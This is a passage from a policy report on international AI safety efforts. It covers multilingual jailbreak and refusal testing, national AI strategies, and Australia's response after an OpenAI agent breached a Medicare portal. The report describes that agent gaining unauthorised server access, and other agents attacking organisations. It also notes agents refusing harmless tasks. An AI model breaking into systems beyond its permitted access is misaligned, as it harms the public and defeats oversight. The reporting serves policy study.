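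The usual remedy is to have people check a sample. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) asks researchers to do this for every language and to record how well the annotators know it. *IndicSafe* (2026), a test in 12 South Asian languages, had bilingual people check 5% of the grader's verdicts. Agreement was about 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, which is

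κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. At 0.64, the grader is useful for finding large differences between languages, but its errors could easily produce a difference of a few points.

### The Network's joint tests

The Network has published three joint tests. The first, in November 2024, was a pilot. The second, in February 2025, included the multilingual test that Vij and colleagues describe, for which the members translated over 6,000 prompts. The third, in July 2025, tested agents, and *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives its full results. The table covers the multilingual test, which Singapore led, and Singapore's part of the agent test, which dealt with fraud and leaks.

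| | Multilingual test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|
| Languages, including English | 10 | 9 |
| Prompts or tasks per language | Up to 699 | 156 |
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open-weight | One closed and one open-weight, unnamed |
| Average share of safe results | 85% and 74% | 46% and 23% |
| Disagreement between grader and people | Up to 19% | 15–36% and 23–41%, for two graders |

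In the multilingual test, every language came within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result, but some gaps on individual topics were larger than the average gap. In French, the overall gap was only about one point, but both models scored 6 to 8 points higher than in English on one set of privacy questions and 8 to 10 points lower on jailbreaking, meaning attempts to talk a model out of its rules. Jailbreaking was generally the weakest area. South Korea's institute counted 127 cases in which an attempt worked only in Korean or only in English because the model's answers differed. Of these, 98 worked only in Korean and 29 only in English, a difference too large to be chance.

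The automatic grader's judgments differed from people's most often in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). Swahili, which has little digital text, was among the four languages where they differed in 5% of cases or fewer, so a shortage of digital text does not predict where automatic grading will fail. The most common cause of disagreement was that the grader often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

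Human judgement was not a perfect standard either. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other, and sometimes a reviewer changed their mind on a second reading. The annotators could also see the grader's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. For the agent test, Singapore kept the verdicts on a separate sheet. That may explain part of the rise in disagreement between the annotators and the grader, although a long series of actions is also harder to judge than a single answer.

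Agents failed a task in the agent test if they did harm, but also if they refused a harmless task or could not complete it, so the low scores do not mean that they did harm in most tasks. In English, agents refused or could not complete about 30% of the harmless tasks. Only one of the two models scored highest in English. With 156 tasks, a score of 40% has a margin of error of about eight points, so most of the differences between languages are too small to interpret. However, the graders were clearly least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili.

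### What translation leaves out

A safety test can be translated perfectly and still not fit local circumstances. Canada's institute tested models in Cantonese and judged the answers by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was no longer wrong. The models also rarely replied fully in Cantonese, and one answered half the prompts in English, so the "Cantonese" scores partly reflected answers in English and Mandarin.

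The Farsi team translated the prompts into formal Farsi, which differs substantially from the informal style people often use with chatbots.

Hate speech is especially hard to translate. "Watermelon", for example, can be a racist insult in American English but means only a fruit in Portuguese. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a Brazilian team, therefore starts from separate collections of English and Portuguese hate speech. The resulting benchmark, MiJaBench, has 43,961 prompts that try to get a model to write abuse about one of 16 groups. The paper tests 14 models on these prompts.

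Refusal rates depended heavily on which group a prompt targeted, varying by up to 42% between groups within a single model. Averaged across models, the English refusal rate was 12 points above the mean for prompts about Black people and 8 points below it for those about disabled people. The differences were smaller in Portuguese, at 5 points above and 4 below, but the groups ranked in much the same order. A single "hate speech" score in either language would have hidden these differences between groups.

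Larger models were not fairer. The refusal rate was 2% for a small version of Alibaba's Qwen model and 16% for a large one. The large version refused 31% of the time when the target was Black people, but only 7% for people with mental disabilities and 8% for people with physical disabilities. Brito and colleagues think models have memorised the kinds of prejudice that Americans discuss most. That would fit the pattern, but the prompts about different groups were based on different hateful statements, some of which may have been easier to recognise. Both collections of hate speech are also machine-generated, so they may not match what Brazilians or Americans write.

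### Has the gap closed in newer models?

MiJaBench used older models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini. More recent results are mixed. *LSR* (2026) reported refusal rates of about 90% in English and 35 to 55% in four West African languages. But an evaluation by South Korea's institute and the American company Scale AI found that models produced less harmful material in Korean than in English.

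*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 1,235 tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive information. The researchers wrote 496 of the tasks and adapted the other 739 from an earlier test, FORTRESS. They varied the language and, for 670 of the tasks, also the setting, for instance by replacing an American military site with a Korean one. Unlike a plain translation, this separates the effect of the language from the effect of the setting. A model might handle Korean well but fail to see why a question about a Korean site is dangerous.

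Lee and colleagues suggest that some models treat Korean itself as a sign of risk. But many of the prompts used jailbreaking tactics, which may have become less effective when translated. When the researchers removed the tactics and asked directly, the closed models were still slightly safer in Korean than in English, while the open-weight models became less safe in Korean. The researchers also reran an older ten-language test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026, and results differed between languages by about 1% or less for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

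The gap may be closing in African languages too. In *AfriGuard* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 92.1% on safety prompts in African languages. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same developer, graded the answers, and AI graders can give higher scores to models like themselves. *AfriGuard* also found that models with higher safety scores in English often had larger gaps between their scores in English and African languages.

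Leading American developers seem able to make a model about as safe in many languages as it is in English, which helps people who use those models. But a clinic or start-up in Lagos that can only afford to run a small open-weight model may get much weaker protection in Yoruba than in English, and the average safety of the industry's best products is a poor guide to the risk it faces.

### Do English fixes carry over?

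Developers keep correcting models after release, which can reopen a gap between languages. Banerjee and colleagues report that factual corrections made in English often failed to take effect in Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. A developer that fixes a fault in English and retests only in English could wrongly believe it had fixed the fault in every language.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) also found that safety training in English alone did not ensure safety in other languages, even for the same kinds of harm. Training carried over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. Developers may therefore not need to train models separately for every language, but languages with no well-resourced relatives would benefit least. Making a small model always reply in the user's language sometimes made it less safe.

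Small changes to a model can sometimes make it safer in other languages. Banerjee and colleagues describe a method that finds the parameters most responsible for harmful answers in each language and adjusts only those, about 3% of the total. It improved safety in all ten languages they tested and preserved the model's general ability. Outside researchers can use it only on open-weight models.

MiJaBench tried a different fix, training a small Llama model to imitate Gemini's refusals but leaving out every prompt about Native Americans. The model's refusal rate on those prompts still rose from 32% to 73%, so protection can spread to a group that the training never mentioned. However, MiJaBench did not test harmless prompts, so the model may partly have learned to refuse more of everything.

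### What local researchers can add

Any well-funded laboratory can do much of this work with hired help, so speaking the language is not enough to make a local institution indispensable. Such a laboratory can pay for translations, have native speakers grade the answers and rerun the test on each new model. Scale AI's test relied on verified native Korean speakers, and Korean policy experts rated how serious each kind of disclosure would be. The Network tested Telugu and Hindi without an Indian institute among its members.

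Local researchers have a clearer advantage in deciding what to test. For the agent test, Kenya's team wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, which are urgent problems there. Someone translating an American list of crimes into Swahili would have had no reason to add them. Local researchers can also track which harms people report and update the test as scams and slang change.

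They may also notice when an answer that looks safe is bad advice. In Farsi, a model refused to reveal defence secrets but then recommended sharing such information through a popular messaging app, and the automatic grader passed the answer. Banerjee and colleagues describe models that did well on standard toxicity measures but gave answers that local annotators from 11 cultures found insulting or harmful. A laboratory could hire those annotators, but it would first have to suspect that its own measure was missing something.

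A country can help design the questions in a joint test without controlling the test itself. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the published records of all three joint tests. Kenya moved from annotating answers to designing tasks, but the records never show it running a model, and Singapore's instruments were used to score the tasks Kenya wrote. The records don't show Canada running a model either, so the division of labour doesn't simply follow national wealth. They don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

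Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects, only two of which controlled both their design and their resources. One was a Ugandan speech recognition project, part of which took about 20 hours of processor time. The other, in South Africa, used university computers and had no outside funding. Neither tested whether models refuse harmful requests, but judging by these two projects, independent testing of small models need not be expensive.

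Keeping a test going is harder than creating one. All 12 projects depended on grants, free credits or other temporary support, and developers change their models every few months. A Swahili safety score from 2025 is of little use to a Kenyan ministry choosing a chatbot in 2027 unless someone has since had the money and access to rerun the test.

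## Why has uptake been so uneven?

Donors and personal contacts explain fairly well where independent AI safety research groups formed, but not which governments set up institutes or passed laws. A capable civil service and a wish for international influence probably mattered more for those decisions. What the institutes and laws covered depended largely on what each government already wanted from AI.

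### How policies spread between governments

Political scientists often distinguish four ways a policy spreads: learning, imitation, competition and pressure. A government may adopt a policy because it has seen evidence that the policy works elsewhere, or copy a government it respects without waiting for evidence. It may also change its rules to avoid losing business to a rival, or because a more powerful government or organisation offers a reward or threatens a penalty.

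Charles Shipan and Craig Volden, two American political scientists, found that all four helped spread anti-smoking rules among 675 US cities between 1975 and 2000. Larger cities were better at learning from earlier adopters and relied less on imitation, perhaps because they had the staff to study what others had done. If countries behave like cities, governments with few AI specialists would be expected to imitate more, and learn less from earlier adopters, than governments with many.

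Australia seems to have learned from others, since it took part in the Network's joint tests and consulted the British institute before opening its own. The governments that endorsed Britain's institute at its launch, before it had tested anything, were closer to imitating. Competition helps explain Japan's AI law, which has no penalties because ministers wanted companies to invest. President Trump's warning to the EU after it fined Google was an attempt to pressure it into regulating less.

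The channels are hard to tell apart, because a government that has merely copied a policy will usually claim to have learned from it. Timing helps, since a government that is learning should wait for results. It also helps to look at which parts of a policy a government adopted. Latin American legislators copied the EU's risk tiers but left out its rules on frontier models, so they were at least choosing among the parts.

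Governments can also adopt similar policies without influencing each other. Faveri and Bhasin (2026) warn in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* that independent responses to the same problem can look like diffusion. ChatGPT reached most of the world within months, and some governments would have written AI policies in 2023 and 2024 even without foreign examples.

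### What national AI strategies contain

Faveri and Bhasin found that 95 countries had published a national AI strategy by the end of 2025. They read 74 strategies available in English, including some updated versions, and recorded the goals, methods and principles in each.

| Element | Strategies, out of 74 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 | 96% |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 | 92% |
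| Building national capacity | 61 | 82% |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 | 80% |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 | 31% |
| National security as a goal | 15 | 20% |

None of these elements measures attention to severe risk. National security comes closest, but a strategy could mention it only to say that the army should use more AI, and some governments cover security in separate documents. About two-thirds of the strategies date from 2022 or earlier, when few governments were discussing frontier models.

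Almost every government has promised ethical AI, which is an easy promise to make. Fewer than 30 of the strategies focus on legislation and regulation, and fewer than 30 encourage public consultation. Governments copying one another would produce this pattern, but so would governments acting independently if they all liked growth and disliked constraints.

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), a study of 13 African countries, comes closer to measuring attention to severe risk. It separates "proximate" risks, such as disinformation and biased algorithms, from "structural" ones, such as the concentration of power, weaker human oversight and advanced systems that pursue harmful goals. All 13 countries' strategies strongly emphasise development. The study rates two strategies high on safety in general (Morocco's and Nigeria's), four medium to high, one medium and six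 low. None of them gives much attention to the structural risks.

The study also covers 35 speeches and statements from ten African governments and the African Union. Ethiopia's strategy rates medium to high on safety, but its leaders' speeches rate low. Its prime minister said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI". A government may therefore care less about safety than its strategy suggests, particularly if officials wrote the strategy for foreign readers.

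Iluobe and Selvan, who believe that African governments should do more about safety, rated the documents themselves and do not report that anyone else checked their ratings. The ratings are therefore most useful for identifying large differences. A high rating can come entirely from provisions on privacy or bias, so it is not evidence of concern about severe risk. No one seems to have published a count of how many of the world's strategies mention loss of control or mass-casualty weapons.

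### Are some publics more worried than others?

Public concern about AI varies widely between countries. In the first half of 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed adults in 25 countries, including more than 28,000 people outside the United States. In the median country, 34% said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. The share was about half in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, but only 16% in South Korea.

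These answers are a poor guide to policy. South Korea, the least worried of the 25 countries, has a law with safety duties for frontier developers. The United States, among the most worried, has no comparable federal law, and Brazil has had a bill stalled in its Congress since 2025. Public concern may still affect how easily a government can act once it wants to. But Pew asked about daily life, so many people were probably thinking of jobs or fake videos rather than engineered pandemics.

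The press may contribute to these differences. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared coverage in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa and found significant differences in which risks the articles mentioned. In all six, however, the category that includes over-reliance on AI and loss of human agency was one of the two least covered. Only about 9% of articles mentioned it. The study predates the incidents of summer 2026, which put rogue AI agents on front pages.

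### Developers, donors and researchers

A domestic frontier developer could encourage AI safety because its staff can move into government, officials can visit its offices, and an accident there would be a local problem. This fits Britain, where DeepMind had been in London for over a decade when the government founded its institute. It does not explain Singapore, which has an institute and an active research community but no frontier developer, or Kenya, which joined the Network with neither a developer nor an institute.

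AI developers can also give a government a domestic industry to protect. South Korea's deputy prime minister would have less reason to reject calls for a slowdown if the country had no AI companies. Having developers therefore does not clearly predict whether a country will do more safety work or less.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a useful test because it has invested heavily in AI. It appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and founded an AI university in Abu Dhabi in 2019. In 2023 a state research institute released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open-weight models. In 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, enough to power several million processors.

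Money and computers have not made the UAE a leader in AI safety. It signed the Bletchley declaration, and researchers at its AI university helped write *Do-Not-Answer*, an early set of questions for testing whether chatbots refuse dangerous requests. But the UAE is not in the Network and has no prominent community working on loss of control. Investors in data centres want customers and electricity, which a country can have without such a community.

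Access to donors probably helps explain where independent groups appear. In Buenos Aires, for example, foreign money helped pay for courses and research on severe risks that no local funder supported. China is the obvious exception, since it has substantial research on frontier safety but almost no philanthropy for it. Access to donors also doesn't explain where government institutes appear, because taxpayers mostly fund them.

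Cause and effect may also run the other way, since funders tend to give to places that already have a community, and the grants then make it larger. Grants and groups would therefore be correlated even if the first grants had made no difference. Groups that started without a grant and never got one would be the best evidence, but they are the least likely to leave a record.

The third explanation is that AI safety spread to places with many machine-learning researchers who could follow the debate in English. Canada fits this explanation, since Mila was already a large centre when Yoshua Bengio turned to safety. India fits it badly, because most of its many AI researchers work in English but few are in the groups that study severe risks.

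Part of the reason may be that so many Indian researchers leave. MacroPolo, an American think tank, traced where researchers who had papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference had studied and where they now worked. Only about a fifth of those with a first degree from India still worked in India. Of all these leading researchers, 47% had a first degree from China and 18% from the United States. Among those working at American institutions, the shares were 38% and 37%.

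These figures are for AI research in general. Nobody seems to have published a similar study of AI safety researchers, although their papers and online profiles would make one possible. If safety researchers migrate in the same way, counts of papers by country understate what India and China have contributed, because papers by someone who studied in Delhi and works in Berkeley count as American. Emigration also leaves fewer potential supervisors, as some Latin American groups have found.

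Emigration is a weaker explanation for China, which kept or attracted back enough researchers to rank second in AI safety papers, broadly defined. A few senior scientists who followed the English-language debate could also introduce the subject to their students and to officials, so the debate did not have to reach every Chinese researcher directly.

### Governments and what they want

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, for example by hiring technical staff and running tests. It should matter most for institutes, and Singapore, with its well-paid and well-organised civil service, fits this expectation. At the other extreme, Iluobe and Selvan point out that most African states have no AI strategy, let alone a body to carry one out.

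State capacity may explain which countries have AI safety institutes and enforce their AI laws better than it explains which countries have such laws. Peru had binding rules on AI before many richer countries did, and copying a law takes far less expertise than testing a model.

Diplomatic ambition explains some of the uptake that capacity can't. Kenya had no testing team when it joined the Network, but its government wants a say in how others govern AI. Britain used the Bletchley summit to lead on a subject where it could not match American or Chinese investment. Singapore gained influence by giving Chinese and American researchers somewhere to meet.

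India had the same ambition but did not go in that direction, since a government can gain prestige from AI without using that prestige to address severe risks. India hosted the largest of the AI summits and used it to promote development and inclusion. The UAE, which will host the summit after next, also wants international influence and has not joined the Network either.

The last explanation is that governments have more urgent problems. Iluobe and Selvan consider the view that AI safety is a luxury that governments take up once people have electricity and clinics. They partly accept this but think it is incomplete, because AI-generated disinformation and misuse of surveillance are already harming Africans. They also think that large technology companies influence what governments treat as a priority. Another reason they give is that a deepfake has a victim who can complain to a politician,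 and existing laws can deal with it, whereas neither is true of the gradual concentration of power.

The explanation based on priorities fits India well, but income alone does not explain the uneven uptake. Nigeria is poorer per person than Egypt, yet its strategy rates high on safety while Egypt's rates low. Japan has long had electricity and clinics and still puts AI adoption first.

Japan's priority is its shortage of workers, which fits the idea that countries neglect severe risk when they have other priorities. But that idea can never be proved wrong if any country that neglects severe risk is assumed to have had another priority. A fair test would measure priorities before looking at AI policy, for instance from budgets or election manifestos. Nobody appears to have done this across many countries.

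The table summarises the test. The last column gives the part of AI safety that each explanation seems to account for best.

| Explanation | Predicts more uptake where | Fits | Does not fit | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic frontier developers | Companies build leading models | Britain | Singapore | Little by itself |
| Access to donors | Grantmakers have contacts | Argentina | China | Independent groups |
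| Research capacity and English-language networks | Many researchers follow the debate | Canada | India | Technical research |
| State capacity | Governments can hire experts | Singapore | Peru | Institutes and enforcement |
| Diplomatic ambition | Governments seek influence over AI | Kenya | UAE | Summits and membership of the Network |
| Competing national priorities | Few needs seem more urgent | India (low uptake) | Japan | What institutes and laws cover |

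There are too few cases to establish what caused the differences in uptake. If each of the six conditions is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, but only a couple of dozen countries have done enough to compare, so most combinations have no example. Britain has had nearly every advantage in the table, so its example cannot show which of them mattered.

The countries are also not independent of one another. If Australia set up an institute because Britain had one, the two institutes are not separate pieces of evidence for state capacity. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, and it is worst when countries influence each other most. Adding more countries to the table would therefore help less than it seems to.

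### Australia before and after the Medicare breach

Comparing one country before and after an event avoids some of these difficulties, since the country's wealth, universities and civil service change little in a few months. Australia had such an event in 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a government website.

The agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on nearly 100 pages of official emails and messages, it first failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in California), it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run instructions on the server without a password, read program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the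 agent had reached patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company told nobody in Australia until 10 September. It then emailed an address for public tip-offs, where staff noticed the message about a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw, rated its impact as low and took the portal offline. This was the government's first known case of this kind, and the officials handling it had not thought to contact Australia's AI Safety Institute. The institute heard nothing until 19 September, when a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had contacted it and warned that people would ask when the institute had been told.

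Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. He complained about OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why government systems had missed the intrusion, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that the company's head, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon said the company had waited to warn people because it wanted to understand the facts first, but now thought it better to warn them with partial information. He also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known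 without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

The committee sent the prime minister its early advice on 12 October. It wanted independent experts inside the leading AI companies and early access to new models for security agencies as a condition of training those models in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Kwon had already said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of incidents.

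On 10 November the government announced that it would legislate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties for frontier AI companies operating in Australia:

- keep security controls in place during development and use;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
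- publish safety and security frameworks;
- adapt when standards change.

A new regulator would enforce the duties, with technical help from the AI Safety Institute. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from an official review of the breach. One was to consider criminal law reforms, possibly including an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. OpenAI faces no prosecution. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

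The committee's final report makes 46 recommendations, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). Evaluators would have "employee-like access" to a company's systems, and companies that train models abroad could meet the requirement through other countries' institutes. That would give the Network a practical use it has so far lacked, but it would also make Australia depend on evaluators it does not control.

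The committee also wants to bar regulators from penalising companies on the basis of what they must disclose about possible unauthorised activity, although regulators could still investigate independently. This would give companies less reason to hide incidents. But a regulator that learns of a breach only from the company might struggle to find other evidence, so the company could escape a penalty by reporting the breach first.

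### How much did the incident change?

The breach cannot explain all of Australia's change of direction. Until 2026 the country had relied mostly on voluntary guidance and existing law. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources described this approach in *Keep Australians safe*, which promises "targeted laws where needed". In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, recommended against mandatory rules for AI. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026) dates the reversal to a speech by Albanese on 15 July 2026, before OpenAI recorded the breach and more than two months before the public heard of it.

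Many Australians were already worried about AI. An August poll by JWS Research, cited by The Straits Times, found that 44% saw it as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. Parliament set up its committee on AI the same month.

The subject of the planned law changed after September. In July the main proposals were about data centres' use of power and water and artists' control over their work, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*. The Attorney-General's Department listed the government's safety priorities as a duty of care for digital companies, privacy, safety at work and consumer protection, which are all AI safety in the broad sense. Albanese and the state premiers discussed the law again on 26 August. The official summary, the Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* (2026), covers energy, water, land and skills but not dangerous models.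 Nearly seven weeks after the disclosure, the government was promising duties on frontier developers and a regulator to enforce them.

The Medicare breach therefore probably shifted the focus of an already planned law towards severe risk. Other events also contributed. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other organisations that summer, and Albanese's government might eventually have reacted to those attacks. Albanese also pointed to the American midterm elections as a sign that AI companies needed public support. Still, the Medicare breach gave Australians a local example involving an institution they trust.

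The political scientist John Kingdon argued that a problem that gets attention leads to a new policy only if a workable proposal and favourable politics are available at the same time. He called such moments policy windows. Australia had all three conditions in autumn 2026, including a place in the legislative timetable for early 2027. This would explain how a breach whose direct effects Albanese called minor could have such a large result.

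In 2026 AI agents attacked real people and organisations during a test at Britain's own institute, which was arguably more embarrassing than the Medicare breach. A House of Commons committee has since called for an AI Safety and Security Bill and a regulator that could pause dangerous training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee found ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any duty to report incidents. But the government had no frontier AI bill under way when the attack happened, and it has not introduced one since.

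It is too early to say that Australia has done more than Britain. The Australian government has not published a draft law, and still has to decide which companies would count as frontier developers, how quickly they would have to report and how large the penalties would be. It also wants those companies to train models in Australia, which gives them some bargaining power over the details.

Incidents may also make uptake more uneven, because a government can respond only to a breach it knows about. Even Australia, which has a well-regarded cybersecurity agency, learned of this one from the company responsible. OpenAI says it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. A country whose ministries keep poor logs and have no contact at the company might never find out about a similar breach.
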